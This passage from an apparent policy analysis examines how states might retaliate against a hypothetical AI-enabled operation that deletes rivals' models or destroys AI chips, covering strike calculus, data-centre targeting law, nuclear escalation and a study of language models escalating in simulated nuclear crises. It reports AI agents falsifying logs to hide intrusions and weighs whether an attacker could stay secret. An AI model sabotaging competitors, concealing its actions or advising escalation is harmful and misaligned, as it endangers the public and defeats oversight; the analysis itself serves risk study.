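A simple calculation shows how discovering the operation could change a government's decision. All the numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the rival gains dominance if the victim does nothing, and q the share of that chance that a strike would remove. L is the victim's loss if the rival does become dominant, and C is the expected cost of the war that might follow a strike. A strike pays if

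p × q × L > C

Suppose that L is 100, C is 20, and a strike would remove half of the danger, so q is 0.5. With these values, the left side exceeds C when p is above 0.4. The victim's leaders first put p at 0.3, which makes the left side 15, so they hold back. They then discover that the rival's AI has crippled their laboratories, and they raise p to 0.6. The left side rises to 30, which favours a strike, although their weapons and the rival's data centres have not changed.

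Discovering the operation raises p because the victim has lost its own AI, which lengthens the rival's lead, and because the rival has shown that it will use its AI against competitors. But the discovery should also raise C, because an enemy with the only frontier AI could do more damage in a war.

| Situation | p | q | C | p × q × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | Hold back |
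| After discovery | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | Strike |
| After discovery, if a strike would achieve less | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | Hold back |
| After discovery, if a war would cost more | 0.6 | 0.5 | 35 | 30 | Hold back |

Leaders could get almost any answer they liked by changing L. If they thought that losing the race meant the end of their country, they might set L at 1,000, and then even a 5% chance of dominance would justify a strike. But a nuclear war could also end their country, so they would have to raise C for the same reason. If they treated domination as an unlimited loss and war as an ordinary one, they would always conclude that they should bomb.

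The formula also assumes that a government must strike now or never. A government that can wait a month may learn who was responsible and whether the home state will shut the AI down, so waiting has some value. Having the option to strike may itself do harm. RAND's game-theory model of the race between the United States and China becomes less stable when it allows pre-emptive strikes, because they increase each side's incentive to compete.

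### How long bombing would delay the attacker

The value of q depends on how long a strike would delay the attacker and what the victim could do with that time. In a published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing capacity, the delay was roughly one to five years. The simulation uses forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress to compare how fast each country would approach superintelligence with and without the strikes.

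In the simulation, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing capacity had surprisingly little effect, because the industry is growing so fast that new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacks on the few factories that make and package advanced chips produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But they worked best early, before there was much evidence that AI was dangerous enough to justify them. By the time the evidence arrived, the target country had already installed most of the chips it needed. Even combined strikes produced no more than three years' delay if they came in the last year before superintelligence. Only continual bombing of each new data centre produced a much longer delay, and that would amount to a long war.

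The country under attack could also respond by taking over its surviving computers and giving nine-tenths of them to its leading laboratory. In the simulation, this nearly cancelled the effect of a combined strike on data centres and chip factories. After some of the weaker strikes on chip supply, the leading laboratory could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. In the formula, q would then be negative, meaning that the strike would make the rival's dominance more likely.

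These results assume that the defender spends whatever is necessary to keep to its schedule, and they cover only attacks on computing capacity. They also describe a race between two countries that both still have AI programs. In the deletion case, a year's delay might be all the victims need, since their developers can train new models in that time, so a strike that would be nearly pointless in an ordinary race could seem worthwhile to them. A year would help very little in the chip case, where the victims have the strongest motive to strike, because replacing their chips takes longer.

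A victim would also have trouble carrying out the strikes. The simulation suggests that a serious attempt would involve several dozen sites, some of which would need more than one hit. Mazarr writes of hundreds of AI-related targets, and argues that neither the United States nor China could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. China would have the harder task, because the United States has far more computing capacity and China's armed forces are less able to operate so far from home.

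The first list of targets would be shorter in the deletion case because the attacker is a single laboratory, but the list would grow, since the laboratory's staff could move the weights to another company's data centre. The home state would probably help them if missiles were falling on its territory, and the state's air defences would also protect most of the sites. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, notes that data centres inside a large country's borders have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

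Data centres abroad have less protection than those in the laboratory's home state. If the laboratory rented some in a small third country, the victim might strike those instead, hoping that the home state would regard the attack as less serious. Such a strike would bring the third country into the conflict and leave the main copies of the AI untouched.

### What followed earlier strikes

States have bombed other states' nuclear programs for reasons close to the ones above, and the responses varied a great deal.

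In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The strike may have made Iraq's leaders want a bomb more, and they put more money and people into a secret weapons program that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

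In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the ruins and did not retaliate. Israel's silence made restraint easier, because the Syrian government did not have to answer a public claim of responsibility. If a state hit by the AI operation bombed data centres to restore deterrence, it would lose this advantage, because the strike would have to be public.

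Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists in June 2025, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel. When American bombers joined the attack, Iran fired at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning and killed nobody. A ceasefire followed within days. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time hitting Iran's military and senior leaders. According to *Data Center Warfare*, Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East.

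That reply included the best-known attacks on data centres so far. On 1 March drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. The attacks disrupted banks and payment services. AWS had designed its service to survive the failure of one group of data centres, but two of the three groups in the Emirates failed together. On 31 March Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, among them Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Another attack around that time damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

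The Gulf attacks show that cheap drones can put a commercial data centre out of action. They are weak evidence of how a state would respond to such a strike in peacetime, because the war had already begun and the data centres were among many targets.

The nuclear cases suggest that a state's response depends on its means and on how much it stands to lose. Iraq and Syria had few good options. Iran had a large stock of missiles, and it used them more widely in 2026, when the attackers targeted its leadership. The home state of a leading AI laboratory would have far greater means than any of these states. It would almost certainly regard a missile strike on its territory as an armed attack, even if it was ashamed of what the laboratory had done.

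None of these countries had nuclear weapons, and no state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new technology. The record also leaves out attacks that governments considered and rejected. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear program before its first test, but President Johnson decided against attacking.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

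A state needs a legal right to use force, which the victim in the deletion case probably lacks. The law of armed conflict separately limits which targets it may strike. Even if a government strikes a lawful target, its use of force may therefore still be illegal.

The main definition of a lawful target is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts much the same definition. It interprets the definition more broadly than most states do, to include some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort.

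Under the usual reading of the law of armed conflict, a data centre that trains a company's next model and serves its customers is a civilian object, even if the model is worth billions. It can lawfully be attacked if an army uses it to choose targets or pass on orders. If an intelligence service covertly used AI to sabotage rival programs, and the sabotage became part of an armed conflict, the machines running that AI would probably also be lawful targets. If a private laboratory carried out the sabotage, its data centre would be harder to classify. The victim would argue that the AI inside was about to attack again, and its opponents would reply that a company's hacking is not military action.

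Governments are weakening the civilian status of data centres by using them for war. According to FPRI (2025), a Philadelphia research institute, the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry. Fortune (2026) reported that David Deptula, a retired American air force general, argued that Americans should accept more data centres because data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, space systems and drones. An enemy could cite the same argument as a legal justification for bombing a data centre.

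Iran's state media gave a reason of this kind for the attack in Bahrain, claiming that the site supported American military and intelligence operations. If that was true, the site may have met the definition. But the treaty applies to particular objects, so naming 18 companies as targets does not make all their buildings lawful targets.

Even when the target is lawful, the attacking state must take precautions to spare civilians, and it may not strike if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It has to count harm to people inside the data centre and to patients whose hospital depends on the centre's software or shares its power supply. The treaty also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A government that said it was bombing a civilian data centre in revenge would be admitting to a violation, whereas one that wanted to disable a military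 AI would at least have a legal argument. Leaders who wanted revenge would therefore have good reason to claim another motive.

### The current argument about striking first

Proposals to bomb data centres predate the attacks in the Gulf. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war between nations, and accepted some risk of nuclear war.

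He was asking governments to enforce a rule that they had announced beforehand, so his argument does not support a laboratory that acts alone and in secret. After the deletion case, a government that agreed with him might well decide that the laboratory's own data centre was the rogue one, since it would be the place where frontier training could continue. Even if a rule had been announced, a country that had never accepted it could still retaliate.

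The CNAS report, whose lead author, Jacob Stokes, used to work in the White House, brought the subject closer to official policy in August 2026. One of the nine recommendations in its summary is to rehearse a crisis in which Washington has to decide whether and how to prevent China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, but none of the nine recommends bombing.

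Press coverage was more dramatic. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented strikes as Stokes's suggestion, but the passages it quotes are more guarded. They discuss sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which could mean either country's, and they put missiles and bombs last, as the option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* adds that Stokes told an online event that American agencies should examine scenarios for disrupting China's efforts. Listing strikes as the most dangerous option falls well short of recommending them, though it implies that they are worth planning for.

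TechRadar also quotes the view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That is plausible for a quiet attack, but much less safe to assume for an operation that erased a whole country's models.

Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded with an editorial that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons and said China would not let "this fantasy succeed", without explaining how. It also pointed to CNAS's links with past American administrations and suggested that the think tank's ideas could become official policy. The editorial gives some idea of how Chinese readers might hear about a real strike, though it was not a government statement and the newspaper had an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless.

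The editorial warns that if a state may call another country's supercomputers a strategic threat, it can say the same of chip plants, power grids and communications hubs. That argument deserves an answer whoever makes it. The simulated strikes partly support it, because bombing data centres alone achieved so little that a determined attacker would soon want to hit chip factories as well. The exercise that CNAS recommends would be a good way to examine this, provided someone plays the Chinese leadership and decides what to hit in return.

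## How the conflict could become nuclear

If a victim state bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed home state, the fighting could grow until one side used nuclear weapons. The operation could also cause a nuclear crisis before anyone fired a missile. Some governments have said that they might answer certain non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. The operation might also damage computers that nuclear forces use, or convince a victim's leaders that the same AI will soon be able to disarm them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the evidence consists of official statements, false alarms, theory and simulations.

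### What the nuclear powers have said

Nuclear powers publish statements, known as declaratory policy, about when they might use their weapons. These statements are partly threats, and most governments deliberately keep them vague. They are a better guide to what a leader could claim a right to do than to what the leader would do.

The most relevant published wording is in the first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian infrastructure or on "warning and attack assessment capabilities", the systems that detect incoming missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took this to cover a debilitating cyberattack or one that badly damaged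 the power grid.

American officials played down the change, saying in remarks published by the Pentagon that they had only clarified a long-standing policy. An essay from NTI, a Washington nonprofit concerned with nuclear risks, called the addition unprecedented. The Obama administration's 2010 review had also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but the essay argued that the two reviews differed dramatically over what counted as extreme.

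The Biden administration dropped the examples but kept the option of using nuclear weapons against some non-nuclear attacks. The Defense Department's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* said nuclear weapons might still help to deter a "narrow range" of such attacks with strategic effect. The department considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* notes that Biden, near the end of his vice presidency, had wanted nuclear weapons to serve only against nuclear attack.

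That wording appears to still be in force. The second Trump administration is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads the command responsible for nuclear forces, described the review in August 2026 and confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reported that two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review in late November.

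The review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, probably with shorter-range and less powerful weapons. Colby wants these options to suit interests he calls "non-existential". He was talking about regional wars, but the loss of an AI industry could also fit that description. A president who has such options might consider using one in a crisis where a large nuclear strike would be unthinkable.

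The table compares the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| State | What it has said about non-nuclear attacks | Whether this reaches the chip case |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2022) | Nuclear weapons may deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effect. | Possibly, above all if the ruined chips served American missile warning. |
| Russia (November 2024) | It may use nuclear weapons if conventional aggression critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or those of Belarus. It may also do so if an enemy acts against facilities whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response. | Yes, if the chips served such a facility. Otherwise it would be a stretch. |
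| China (since 1964) | It will not be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. | No. |
| United Kingdom | It would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. It deliberately leaves the details open. | The wording does not exclude it. |
| France | Its weapons protect vital interests, which it does not define, against aggression by a state. | Only if France blamed a state and regarded the lost systems as vital. |

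China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is the clearest policy on whether a non-nuclear attack could bring a nuclear response, but American defence officials doubt that it would hold. They have written that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command system. China rejects such claims. An attacker that relied on the pledge would be assuming that Chinese leaders would keep it even while their warning systems were failing.

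Britain has come closest to anticipating such an operation in its nuclear policy. It promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but since 2021 it has reserved the right to reconsider this promise if emerging technologies could have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. The United States made a similar reservation in 2018. These promises would matter only if the laboratory were in a country without nuclear weapons, so they would not protect the United States or China, where the leading laboratories are.

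In the chip case, most of the nuclear powers could cite their published policies to support a nuclear threat. But none of the policies requires a government to carry out such a threat, and all of them mainly concern hostile states, so they would apply poorly to a laboratory that had acted alone. The deletion case is further from any of these thresholds, because nobody died and no military system failed. A government would have to argue that its AI companies had become infrastructure essential to the country's survival.

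### When nuclear forces share their computers

Many of the systems that detect missiles and carry orders serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2018 that this entanglement is dangerous even if no government wants to make nuclear threats. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war might attack the satellites to get its own conventional missiles past American defences, and unintentionally weaken American warning of a nuclear attack.

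Acton described several ways in which this could lead to nuclear use. The state under attack might believe that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, or it might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might also be confident that it could retaliate but worry about losing the information it needed to destroy enemy weapons before launch or intercept them in flight, and so limit the damage of a nuclear war. It would then have a reason to act while it still had that information.

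AI chips could matter to nuclear forces in three ways. They might sort images from radars and satellites, run in a commercial cloud that carries military messages, or help find the other side's mobile missile launchers. Destroying the chips that help find launchers would leave the owner's deterrent intact, but its generals would lose the means to limit damage from an enemy strike and might urge their leaders to act on the last good images they had.

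Acton focused mainly on wars already under way. In peacetime, officers are less likely to expect a nuclear attack, but they also can't attribute the damage to a conventional battle. In the chip case, their best reassurance would be that civilian chips were failing everywhere too.

American war plans give Russia and China reason to fear that a sudden failure of their military computers could be the start of an attack to disable their nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that the United States has long wanted to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons on the ground, intercept them or disable them by other means. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that these plans encourage Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons arrive. Colby reportedly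 wants to give such plans less emphasis. That could ease the fear, but a rival would be unlikely to rely on press reports about a classified review.

#### How far armed forces depend on commercial AI

Armed forces use a great deal of commercial computing. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, covering data at every level of classification. Military AI now often comes from private companies through contracts and partnerships, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 participants. *Converging Risks* warns that armed forces do not fully control this equipment, and that the rules for dividing scarce computing power between military and civilian users in a crisis may be unclear. After the chip case, the military and hospitals could compete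 for the same surviving machines.

An attack can also disrupt military AI indirectly, by cutting off the electricity or data links it needs. The Federation of American Scientists worries that operators who rely on AI for analysis will become worse at doing it themselves. A warning officer who seldom reads raw radar data might misread it during the six hours when it is all they have.

None of this proves that any country's nuclear warning or launch systems depend on commercial AI chips. The Nautilus Institute's *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* defines the American nuclear command system as a survivable network with dedicated links from the president to the nuclear forces. Governments do not publish which chips process their early-warning data, how much supporting work they have moved to commercial clouds, or how quickly their officers could return to older methods. Outsiders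 know even less about the Russian and Chinese systems than about the American one.

This secrecy seriously weakens the claim that a worldwide attack on chips could spare nuclear forces. The laboratory in the chip case could not get a list of chips to avoid. If it broke into military networks to make one and someone noticed, the intrusion would look like preparation for a first strike on those forces.

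### The fear of being disarmed

A nuclear deterrent works only if a country could still retaliate after a first strike. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, also of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed how AI might threaten that ability. An attacker could try to find and destroy every nuclear weapon at once, cut the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

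After the operation, a victim's leaders would have reason to fear that their missiles might never again be as useful as they were that day. An AI would have just defeated some of the country's best cyber defences, and nobody would yet know how. It might be able to enter the launch networks next. Even if it couldn't yet, it would improve while the victim's own AI programs were in ruins.

The reply is that being able to break into companies is weak evidence of being able to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney points out that a state can physically isolate its nuclear command systems from other networks. He thinks that even a more exotic attack, in which swarms of tiny drones jam the missile launchers, might leave dozens of usable warheads.

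Submarines are even harder to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. These submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the searcher would have to cover tens of millions of square miles, and the defender could mislead it by playing recordings of submarines.

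Mobile launchers are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, because finding a launcher in satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition AI does well. But the owner can move launchers at night or under cloud, hide them in tunnels and build decoys. These measures are cheap enough that a state that had just lost its AI industry could still afford them.

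Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard an attack on command networks as perhaps the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response. Even if a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles, the digital links between it and the weapons may be vulnerable. Physical separation does not guarantee safety either. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuge controls that were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. However, an attacker cannot rehearse such an operation against the real target, so it cannot be sure that every link will fail.

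#### Why belief can matter more than fact

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and that AI gives its rival a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the rival will sink all ten with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The rival therefore has a 40% chance of missing at least one submarine, which could carry as many as 200 warheads. No sensible government would attack at those odds. But the owner of the submarines could still reasonably fear an attack, because it would have a 60% chance of losing them all and might not want to rely on its rival being sensible.

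In practice, nobody would know the figure. If a rival covered the ocean floor with sensors, other states would probably notice and adapt. Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if it used better AI to analyse intelligence it already collected. If AI improved faster than nuclear forces could adapt, a deterrent would be vulnerable at times, and its owner might not be able to tell when.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a mistaken belief that a rival can find a state's nuclear weapons may undermine deterrence. Nuclear powers would then move toward hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. They might also automate launches or delegate launch authority in advance, as vulnerable teams considered doing in the wargame on cyber exploits. Either step would make an accidental war more likely.

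The attacker would have trouble calming these fears. It could say truthfully that it had never touched a nuclear system, but a victim that had failed to detect the first intrusion could not be confident of detecting another. Even if engineers found and removed malicious code from a command network, they could not prove that none was left.

### The chip case from outage to alert

In the chip case, missile-warning officers in one nuclear-armed state have poorer information for six hours. The invented timeline below follows that state and a nuclear-armed rival that had no part in the attack.

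| Hour | What happens | Decision that could stop the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI chips fail worldwide. The state's radars and satellites still work, but its officers lose the software that sorts the images. | Officers report a computer failure and switch to older methods. |
| 1 | Companies and hospitals in many countries report the same failures. | Commanders realise that nobody needs to disable foreign hospitals to blind their missile warning. |
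| 2 | Ministers meet. Some suspect that the rival has begun an attack. | The head of government calls the rival before changing the alert level, and hears that it has lost chips too. |
| 3 | The head of government orders mobile launchers out of their bases so that they would survive a strike. | The state delays the order, or explains it to other nuclear powers beforehand. |
| 4 | The rival notices launchers moving, but its own image analysis has failed. | The rival leaves its forces where they are and asks what is going on. |
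| 5 | A radar operator sees something that could be a missile. | Officers wait for a different sensor to confirm it. |
| 6 | Backup computers restore the normal picture, which shows no attack. | The state recalls the launchers and tells its rival. |

Most of these decisions have few drawbacks, and there is a precedent for officers making them well. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. The Defense Department's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* likewise stresses that American missiles are under several layers of control and that any decision to use them would follow a deliberative process.

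The officers in 1980 could rely on their sensors. In the chip case the sensors still work but are harder to read, and the rival may have the same problem. The fifth hour is the most dangerous, because a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. If the state has already moved its launchers and the rival has moved its own in response, an unclear radar signal will look much more like a real attack than it would on a quiet day.

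For that reason, the call in the second hour is probably the most valuable step in the table. The state has no particular reason to trust what its rival says, but it can check part of the account, because failures at hospitals and data centres are hard to fake. A leader who moves the launchers first will have to make the same call later, when the rival is also frightened.

The state would still fear being disarmed after the blackout ended. It might keep its launchers dispersed for weeks while engineers searched its command network, and other nuclear powers would have to decide how long they could watch without dispersing their own.

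### What an AI adviser might recommend

Leaders in such a crisis might ask an AI system for advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

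Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described but not numerically ranked. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and only that model knew this was an accident.

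The models showed little sign of the human taboo around nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led opponents to counter-escalate more often than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and under pressure they at most reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne describes it as a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a set time. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with deadlines. The argument that a deterrent will be worthless within a year creates this kind of deadline. A leader who had tested an AI adviser only in slow exercises might therefore get very different advice in a fast crisis.

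These results concern AI advisers and provide almost no evidence about how governments would behave. No human made decisions in the games, and 21 games is a small sample for three models and seven scenarios. Every game ended with a winner, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis ended with concessions from both sides. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Payne does cite an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

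The deletions would deprive the victims of their best AI advisers, while the home state could still consult the laboratory's system. If that system advised a firm response to every threat, the home state would receive the more dangerous advice when it was already tempted to overestimate its strength.

### Why leaders would probably hold back

A nuclear strike would not restore deleted models or ruined chips. In the deletion case, a leader who ordered one would be risking whole cities to retaliate for the loss of about a year's work.

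Nuclear weapons, however, could set back the attacker's AI development where conventional weapons might not. The top rung of Delaney's escalation ladder is a nuclear explosion high above the attacker's country, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse. He thinks a few such explosions could delay AI development by years, and Mazarr doubts that conventional strikes would be effective. A victim convinced that it faced permanent domination might therefore see a use for nuclear weapons.

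A state that attacked with an electromagnetic pulse would have to expect a nuclear reply. The pulse would black out hospitals and water systems as well as its intended targets, and people in the laboratory's home state would die within days. The home state's submarines at sea would be out of reach, and armed forces design their most important nuclear systems to withstand such a pulse. A copy of the laboratory's AI might also survive abroad.

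Colby himself told the August conference that political leaders would probably refuse to carry out plans whose harm far exceeded the stakes. He was arguing for smaller nuclear weapons. Yet using even a small one would break a custom of non-use that has lasted since 1945, and no government could be sure that the other side would answer with a weapon of the same size.

If Fearon is right that even AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed equal, the victim would also have less need to use its nuclear weapons than its leaders might feel. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of disputes between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital. A victim that lost its AI industry but kept its submarines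 would be in a position similar to Russia's.

Deliberate nuclear retaliation is therefore very unlikely in all four cases. The chip case is still by far the most dangerous, because for six hours a government might believe it was already under nuclear attack, and the arguments for restraint would then be far less persuasive.

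## Whether the attacker could avoid retaliation

The attacker would probably expect no serious response to the operation, and it could have four reasons for thinking so. Each reason depends on several assumptions and fails if any one of them is false.

| Ground | What the attacker has to assume |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness: the victims cannot respond | The operation removes every serious means of retaliation the victims have, before they can use any of them, and the effect lasts. |
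| Secrecy: nobody finds out who did it | The operation leaves no usable evidence, and the victims cannot work out the answer from motive. |
| Mildness: the victims put up with it | The damage is small and repairable, and the victims know this. They value what they have lost at less than the cost of hitting back. |
| Acceptance: the victims come to agree | They believe that AI was about to cause a catastrophe and that nothing gentler would have prevented it. They trust the attacker not to exploit the result. |

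An attacker can't freely combine these ways of avoiding retaliation. An act large enough to disarm a nuclear power is not mild, and victims can't accept the reasons of an attacker that is still hiding.

### Leaving the victims unable to respond

A state with the only frontier AI would not necessarily be safe from retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI governance researchers Patell and Guest (2026), defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. They point out that a state has this advantage only if it has cut the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can bear, which would take a series of difficult technical achievements.

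Expected harm can be high even when failure is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker is 99% sure of disarming its rival and failure would kill five million people. The attacker would be accepting 50,000 expected deaths to stop some companies from training models.

The attacker does not try to disarm anyone in any of the four cases. To do so in the deletion case, the laboratory would have to defeat submarines and mobile launchers designed to survive a first strike. If the rival noticed the attempt, it would have a reason to launch its missiles that it did not have when it had lost only its AI models. The laboratory would also have to stop the other four victim states from imposing sanctions, seizing assets and closing their markets.

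The attacker might more plausibly hope that its victims could retaliate but wouldn't dare to, because its AI would soon give it far better weapons. That prospect might deter a small country that has no nuclear weapons and depends on the attacker's home state for trade. It is unlikely to deter a nuclear-armed rival, because the weapons would probably come too late. Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, since people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. Until then, the rival's forces would work as well as before, and its leaders would know that their position might only get worse.

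### Keeping it secret

The quiet case is the only one in which secrecy is a realistic plan, and even there it holds for just eight months. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone notices the sabotage. The chance of getting through eight months is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

and the chance of getting through two years is about 0.08. A government that wanted to hold its rival back for longer would have to keep taking that risk, and every additional laboratory it sabotaged would add to it. The attacker's own staff could also talk.

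The intrusions of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether an attacker could stay hidden. Australian officials did not know about the intrusion into their Medicare portal until OpenAI told them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, but METR could still estimate how many had taken part. An operation that stopped a whole industry would leave investigators much more evidence than the Medicare intrusion did.

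Even if the attacker left no technical evidence, everyone would ask who had gained. In the deletion case, eleven developers lose their models and one well-known laboratory keeps its own. The laboratory could erase some of its models as cover, but it would then have to spend months pretending to rebuild them, and a suspiciously good new model would give it away. If it really gave up its lead, it would draw less suspicion, but it would also lose much of what a selfish attacker would want from the operation.

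A rival that suspected the laboratory would quickly suspect its government too. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The Chinese researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. A rival that thinks this way would need little evidence against a particular company before it blamed the company's home state.

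Concealing responsibility for the attack could also be more dangerous than admitting it. In the first hours of the chip case, the state with impaired missile warning suspects another nuclear power that had no part in the attack. If no evidence against the laboratory ever emerged, that suspicion might last for years. The laboratory would have escaped retaliation by leaving another country to suffer it, and a nuclear war between those two states would almost certainly harm the laboratory too.

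### Doing little damage

Victims of cyberattacks have mostly responded mildly, so an attacker might expect its rivals to tolerate an operation that did no permanent damage. Mazarr gives this some support when he says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They regard the race as gradual and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Officials who believed this could treat the loss of a few models as an expensive setback.

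But the price of the lost models may be a poor measure of the damage. If the developers in the deletion case were three months behind the laboratory and needed nine months to retrain their models, they would end up a year behind, because the laboratory would have kept working. Patell and Guest note that AI progress may compound, so that a small early lead grows into a much larger one. If a victim's leaders expected that, they would care far more about the extra nine months than about the cost of retraining. Mazarr himself accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality here, and that a single, profound threshold could make states fear strategic defeat. Losing every frontier model overnight could cause the same fear.

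An attacker that did only mild damage would also have to keep striking to make the halt last. A victim might tolerate one operation as an isolated loss, but it would have trouble explaining to its public why it was tolerating repeated attacks.

The argument that a mild attack would avoid retaliation is therefore most convincing in the quiet case, where one laboratory loses a year and nobody outside the government needs to know. It fails in the chip case, because patients have died and the chips will take years to replace. In the unordered case, the damage is the same as in the deletion case, but the victims could hardly treat it as limited until they knew that the AI had stopped.

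### Persuading the victims that it was right

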